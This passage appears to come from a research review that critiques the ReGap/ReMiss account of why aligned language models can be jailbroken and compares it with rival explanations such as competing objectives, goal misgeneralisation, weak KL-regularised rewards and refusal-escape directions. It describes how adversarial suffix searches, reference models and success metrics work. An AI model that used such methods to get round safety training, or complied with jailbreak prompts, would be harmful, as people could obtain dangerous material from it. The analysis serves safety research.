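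The researchers also replaced the reference model with TinyLlama, a much smaller pretrained model (1.1 billion parameters). The ten-attempt rate stayed at 10.6%, while the one-attempt rate fell from 4.8% to zero. An attacker might therefore be able to use almost any open pretrained model as the reference.

TinyLlama fits the theory poorly as a reference model for Llama-2's chat model, because the chat model was not trained from it. The log-ratio between the two therefore mixes the effects of alignment training with every other difference between them. If the attack works about as well with this log-ratio, the reference model may help mainly by keeping the search stable.

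The same problem affects the main results. Xie and colleagues used the pretrained Llama-2-7B as the reference model for ReMiss, even in attacks on Mistral-7B, which comes from a different pretrained model, and Vicuna-13B, which comes from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. For these targets, ReGap only approximates the difference in implicit reward, and there is no particular reason for misspecification to begin at a ReGap of exactly zero.

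### ReGap as a predictor of success

A good search objective should separate prompts that work from prompts that don't. Xie and colleagues tested how well ReGap and the target loss do this on Vicuna-13B, using prompts from both ReMiss and AdvPrompter. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen successful prompt has a lower value on the metric than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. ReGap had an AUROC of 0.97, and the target loss had 0.82. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always worked.

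The misspecification account predicts this result, but part of it follows from the way Xie and colleagues measured success. On AdvBench, the harmless answer in ReGap is usually a refusal, and lowering ReGap tends to make that refusal less likely. The default test counts an attack as successful when refusal phrases are absent, so it overlaps with what ReGap measures. The target loss lacks this advantage because it doesn't include refusals.

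Pooling the two systems' prompts may also have raised ReGap's AUROC. ReMiss's prompts have a low ReGap because ReMiss selects for it, and they also succeed more often than AdvPrompter's. Some of the 0.97 AUROC could therefore reflect which system wrote a prompt. Calculating AUROC separately for each system's prompts would show whether it does.

Xie and colleagues don't report how well ReGap predicts success without the reference model. This simpler quantity measures how much more likely the target model is to give the harmful answer than the refusal. If it predicted success equally well, the AUROC would show only that models comply when compliance is more probable than refusal, which is uncontroversial. They did try this quantity as an objective for attacks, where it failed on Llama-2.

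### Checking whether the answers were harmful

Matching refusal phrases is a crude way to test whether an attack worked, and Paulus and colleagues give examples of it failing. The test marked one attack as a failure because the answer apologised, although it then supplied the harmful material. Another answer only explained how to recognise cyberbullying, but the test marked it as a success because it contained no refusal phrase. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024) labelled 800 answers by hand and found that prompts with a lower target loss drew fewer refusals but more incomplete or off-topic answers, so over 80% of attacks still failed.

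A stricter test can also change which attack looks best. Paulus and colleagues regraded some of their results with StrongREJECT, which uses GPT-4 to score how much an answer helps with the harmful request. AdvPrompter's success rate within ten attempts on Vicuna-7B fell from 87.5% to 72.8%. They write that the order of the methods did not change. This is true for ten attempts, but with one attempt on Mistral-7B, GCG moved from last of the three attacks to first.

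To check their results further, Xie and colleagues had LlamaGuard classify the answers as safe or unsafe and had GPT-4 grade them using the StrongREJECT method. ReMiss beat AdvPrompter on both checks, so its lead doesn't depend on the list of refusal phrases. LlamaGuard is the more independent check, because Xie and colleagues describe the GPT-4 grading as a judgement of whether the model properly refused. The AUROC comparison is less secure because it relies only on the phrase list.

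### Successful attacks with a positive ReGap

If jailbreaks work by exploiting misspecified rewards, successful attacks should have a ReGap near or below zero. Xie and colleagues compared ReGap before and after adding the suffixes. It was positive and fairly uniform on the plain requests. With the suffixes, it dropped to around zero on most target models and was negative for nearly half of the requests. That share is close to the single-attempt success rates on the two Vicuna models, 48% and 49%.

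On Llama-2, however, ReGap stayed positive for every request, even with a suffix. Xie and colleagues took this as a sign that the model is robust, which fits the low success rates of attacks on it. But attacks still counted as successful on about 5 requests with one attempt, and on about 11 with ten. By the paper's strict definition, the reward was correctly specified on the Llama-2 prompts that were measured, so misspecification can't explain those successes.

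These few successes have several possible explanations. The phrase list may have counted harmless answers as successes. The ReGap values may have been close enough to zero to fall under the looser reading of the metric, although Xie and colleagues give no threshold for this. Or alignment training may have pushed the model towards refusing, but too weakly to outweigh pretraining. It would be practical to read each answer and look up its ReGap, since there are so few.

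## Other explanations of jailbreaks, and where they part from this one

Most other explanations of jailbreaks, whether proposed before or after Xie and colleagues' own, don't require the training reward to be wrong.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The best-known early account is *Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, which describes two ways in which safety training fails. With "competing objectives", a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. An attacker might tell the model to open its answer by agreeing, which makes a refusal an odd way to continue. With "mismatched generalisation", the model learned in pretraining to understand some kind of input that safety training never covered, such as text in an unusual encoding, so it can follow the request but hasn't learned to refuse it.

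Wei and colleagues labelled the answers by hand. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer was both harmful and relevant to the original request, which is stricter than checking that the answer contains no refusal phrases.

Both ideas can easily be restated in terms of rewards. Competing objectives could produce a reward that scores a helpful but harmful answer above a refusal, and mismatched generalisation resembles Xie and colleagues' point about unfamiliar prompts. But both ideas explain jailbreaks equally well if the reward was fine and the language model generalised badly, the possibility that later writers took up.

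### Goal misgeneralisation

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the training signal was right and that models learned the wrong rule from it. The essay considers only clearly unacceptable requests, such as those for instructions for making a nerve agent. No annotator marked such instructions as a good answer, so the signal was correct for these requests. The models also seem to recognize that these answers are harmful, even while giving them. Companies have strong commercial and legal reasons to stop jailbreaks, yet attackers have got past refusals just by translating a request or changing its format.

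A person who understood the rule against helping with serious harm would apply it in any language. On this explanation, the models instead learned narrow substitutes for the rule, which produce refusals on familiar prompts but fail on others. This would also explain why fixing one jailbreak does so little to prevent the next.

One commenter objected that a language model can play many characters, rather than being a single agent with a single goal, and that many jailbreaks work by switching to a different character. The usual assistant may still have good values, but another character is answering. Other jailbreaks deceive the assistant with a story in which answering is the right thing to do. In those cases the assistant is gullible, and the commenter takes the stories' success as a sign that it has learned some morality.

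The author replied that safety depends on the whole system, so training should also make the assistant hard to displace. Another participant doubted that deception explains most jailbreaks, since a gibberish suffix contains no false claim.

The essay has a different weakness as an argument against Xie and colleagues. It infers a correct training signal from correct labels. Correct labels would rule out bad labelling, but the reward model could still generalise badly, which is Xie and colleagues' other explanation.

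Lukas summarises a conference paper showing that a reward model with a low training error can still produce a bad language model. This can happen even with the usual KL penalty if every prompt has some bad answer that the reference model is very unlikely to give. That condition probably holds in practice, because language models assign a tiny probability to almost all possible answers. Lukas gives the example of a harmful answer in a bizarre style, which is so rare in the data that the reward model can score it highly by mistake and still have a low training error.

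This result supports Xie and colleagues' view. In this scenario the annotators are right, the reward model passes its tests and the language model does exactly what earns the most reward, so the fault lies in the reward. But this is a worst-case analysis. It proves that such a reward model could exist, and Lukas leaves open how often real training produces one. The theorem also concerns performance averaged over prompts. A chatbot that fails only on rare attack prompts would do well by that measure, so the theorem doesn't describe the typical jailbreak.

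### A sound reward that is too weak

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, argue that the standard training objective leaves a model able to give harmful answers even when the reward is good. They divide a prompt into a concept (the harmful subject matter) and a query (the wording around it), and the attacker can change only the query. They assume that pretraining taught the model many harmful answers for each harmful concept, and that alignment training makes these answers less likely without removing them.

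A query jailbreaks the model if it raises the total probability of harmful answers to some threshold p. The threshold can be low, because an attacker who keeps asking needs only about 1/p attempts to get one harmful answer. Su and colleagues prove that an attacker who can shift the model's output probabilities by a distance ε succeeds with probability at least:

1 − γₛ · (1 − Φ(a))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. a grows with ε and with the number of harmful answers relative to safe ones. γₛ reflects how heavily alignment training has concentrated models in the region the attacker can't push into harm. If Φ(a) is 0.9 and γₛ is 2, the attacker succeeds at least 80% of the time. If γₛ is 10, the guaranteed success rate drops to zero.

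Su and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee that a model can be jailbroken if its alignment training worked well enough, though they call jailbreaks "unavoidable". The theorem also assumes that rewording a query can shift the output by ε, which is much of what an explanation of jailbreaks has to account for.

Their argument about the KL penalty is more useful here. Under this penalty, the best possible model only rescales the reference model's probabilities and never sets one to zero, so any harmful answer that was possible before alignment training stays possible afterwards, even with a perfect reward. This matters little while the probability is tiny, but it allows attacks with a positive ReGap, where the reward is correct but too weak to outweigh what the model learned in pretraining.

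Su and colleagues tested a remedy that left the preference data unchanged. For harmful prompts, they compared the model with the reference model's behaviour on a safer version of the prompt, which began with a reminder to follow ethical standards. The average success rate over plain requests and ten kinds of attack fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench and from 28.4% to 20.9% on 100 AdvBench requests. The model's score on a helpfulness test fell from 6.8 to 6.6 out of 10.

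This experiment changes one part of alignment training and checks whether jailbreaks become rarer. The result suggests that some of the vulnerability comes from the pull towards the reference model and not from wrong preferences, although most of the attacks that worked before the change still worked after it. Xie and colleagues have no comparable experiment.

### How refusals fail inside the network

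In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for the weakness in the finished network. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Chen, Liu and Cao write a harmful prompt and its jailbreak version as two grids of these numbers, fill any gaps with zeros so the grids are the same size, and move in a straight line from one to the other.

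Along the way, they calculate which small changes to the numbers would push the model from refusing towards answering. They then remove the part of those changes that would affect how the model represents the harm in the request, which leaves a "refusal-escape direction". An ideal model would have no such direction, because its refusals would depend only on the harm.

Chen, Liu and Cao prove that such a direction splits exactly into contributions from the network's components. They also prove that removing it completely can conflict with being helpful, because the same components handle harmful and harmless requests. The conflict arises only if the two tasks require the components to behave differently. That seems likely, but they don't prove it for real models.

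Their experiments covered five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and five attacks, with 100 successful jailbreaks for each pairing of model and attack. At the points they checked, refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering. In many cases the model complied within the first 5% of the path. The most consistent contribution came from the part of the final answer-or-refuse signal that doesn't depend on the model's representation of harm. This fits the claim in the LessWrong post that models detect harm while they comply.

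The near-total share is less impressive than it sounds, because the experiments represent harm by one direction in a space with many thousands of dimensions. Removing a single direction usually removes very little, so almost any shift towards answering would count as an escape. Chen, Liu and Cao also leave comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewordings to future work.

Training could leave refusal-escape directions in the network either because the reward was wrong or because the model learned badly from a sound reward, so an account based on these directions is compatible with both explanations.

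### Safety-Net

Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, treat an attack as alignment towards the opposite goal, carried out after training. The developer trained the model to maximise a safety reward, R_safe, and the attacker searches for prompts that maximise an unsafe one, R_unsafe. Safety-Net measures how much protection the safety training still offers:

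Safety-Net(x) = average R_unsafe under π_unsafe − average R_unsafe under π_attacked

Here π_unsafe is a model that maximises the unsafe reward without restriction. The other model, π_attacked, starts from the safety-trained model and maximises the unsafe reward while staying close to its starting point. If the difference is near zero, the attacker loses almost nothing by having to start from a safe model. Beetham and colleagues prove an upper bound, taken over all answers y:

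Safety-Net(x) ≤ max [R_unsafe(x, y) − R_safe(x, y)] − min [R_unsafe(x, y) − R_safe(x, y)]

If the two rewards agree on every answer, the right-hand side is zero and the model has no protection. Beetham and colleagues say that a higher bound is better for the model, but an upper bound can only show that protection is low, because a model with a high bound could still have a Safety-Net of zero.

Nobody can compute these quantities exactly, so the researchers use a rough estimate. For each AdvBench request, they generate ten suffixes and measure the perplexity of "Sure" as the start of the model's answer with each suffix. The estimate is the difference between the highest and lowest perplexities. Models with higher estimates, such as Llama-2-7B, tended to resist attacks better than those with lower estimates, such as Falcon-7B. Pythia-7B was an exception because it was easy to attack despite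 a fairly high estimate.

ReGap compares two answers to one prompt under two models, while the Safety-Net estimate measures a whole model by comparing prompts, using one opening word and no reference model. The Safety-Net estimate is therefore closer to the target loss and shares its weakness of tracking a particular string. The two measures also differ in what they assume about training. Safety-Net's definition doesn't require the safety reward to be wrong, so an attacker could get past a model whose developers had specified its reward perfectly.

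### Rival explanations or different levels of description

Several of these accounts can be true at once. Refusal-escape directions describe how a failure passes through the network, and Safety-Net describes how much resistance a model has left. Neither contradicts the claim that a bad reward caused the problem. Su and colleagues disagree with Xie and colleagues only about how much of the problem a correct reward would solve.

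The LessWrong essay conflicts with Xie and colleagues' claim because it holds that the reward was sound and the model generalised badly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda, had already named this kind of failure the "reward-result gap", which is the difference between the reward model and the reward that an observer would infer from the trained system's behaviour. ReGap uses only the inferred reward, so it can't detect this gap. Jailbreak prompts are inputs crafted by an adversary, which the agenda lists among the gap's possible causes.

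Calling a jailbreak a ranking error may only redescribe it, not explain it. Xie and colleagues infer the reward from the model's own probabilities, so saying that this implicit reward misranks the answers is largely another way of saying that the model complies when it should refuse.

The comparison with the reference model shows whether fine-tuning pushed the model in the wrong direction. Even as a redescription of the model's behaviour, ReGap is clearly good for finding jailbreaks. But for a ranking error to count as a cause, someone has to measure the reward separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

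### Scoring jailbreaks with the training reward

This is possible wherever developers trained a separate reward model and kept it. Researchers would collect prompts that jailbroke the language model, then use the reward model to score a refusal and the language model's harmful answer. They would do the same for failed attacks, for comparison. If they also had β and the reference model, they could calculate how a perfectly trained model would respond to each prompt.

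In the earlier example of a reward too weak to outweigh pretraining, the refusal scored 2 points higher and β was 1. If β were 0.1 instead, a perfectly trained model would almost always refuse, so a model that complied must have learned badly. The table gives the main outcomes for a prompt that succeeded as a jailbreak.

| Score from the training reward | Perfectly trained model | Likely explanation | Natural remedy |
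|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer higher | Complies | Misspecified reward | Correct the reward model |
| Refusal higher, but not by enough | Complies | Reward too weak against pretraining | Lower β or change the reference |
| Refusal higher by a wide margin | Refuses | Goal misgeneralisation | Train on attack prompts with the same reward |

The test could refute the misspecification account more easily than confirm it. In reinforcement learning, a reward model influences the language model only through the prompts used in training. If an attacker invents a suffix after training, the reward model's score for the resulting prompt played no part in training the language model, even if that score is wrong. The two networks may just have failed on the same unfamiliar input.

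This is a problem for Xie and colleagues' argument that rewards generalise poorly to unfamiliar prompts. Reward errors on such prompts can cause jailbreaks only if training included prompts similar enough for the language model to learn from the errors. To test whether these errors cause jailbreaks, researchers would have to correct the reward model, retrain the language model and see whether the attacks stop working.

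No published study seems to have run the scoring test on ordinary jailbreaks. Rando and Tramèr ran a similar test for backdoors by measuring their reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger, but they had poisoned the model's training labels themselves.

The closest work on ordinary jailbreaks is *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), which tested ten public reward models on 28 kinds of altered input, including typos, paraphrases and simple ciphers. One alteration puts a well-known jailbreak prompt in front of a safety question to test whether the reward model then scores the harmful answer above the safe one. All ten models were less accurate on altered inputs, in many cases falling below chance.

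Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model in the standard way. Its accuracy on safety questions fell from 84.6% to an average of 75.3% across all the alterations. That average mixes jailbreak prompts with typos and paraphrases, and the training data contained no examples specifically about safety. The study makes it more plausible that reward models misrank answers to jailbreak prompts, but it doesn't show that the reward model behind any particular chatbot did so.

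*Break the Breakout* (2024), which used 619 jailbreak prompts to study defences, contains a more direct hint. The researchers scored answers with a published reward model for harmfulness, but it marked some safe answers as harmful when they were scored together with certain jailbreak prompts, so the researchers scored the answers without the prompts. The error is in the direction that would support Xie and colleagues' account, because it makes a refusal look worse. But it isn't necessarily a ranking error, since a harmful answer to the same prompt might have scored even worse.

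No later work seems to use or dispute ReGap. *Blink of an eye* (2025) describes a jailbreak detector that resembles ReGap, based on the log-ratio between an aligned model and a version fine-tuned to stop refusing. The detector caught at most 10% of the jailbreaks in any category when it was applied to the models' answers. Unlike ReGap, it scores a single text and doesn't compare a harmful answer with a harmless one, so its poor results are weak evidence of how well ReGap would detect jailbreaks.
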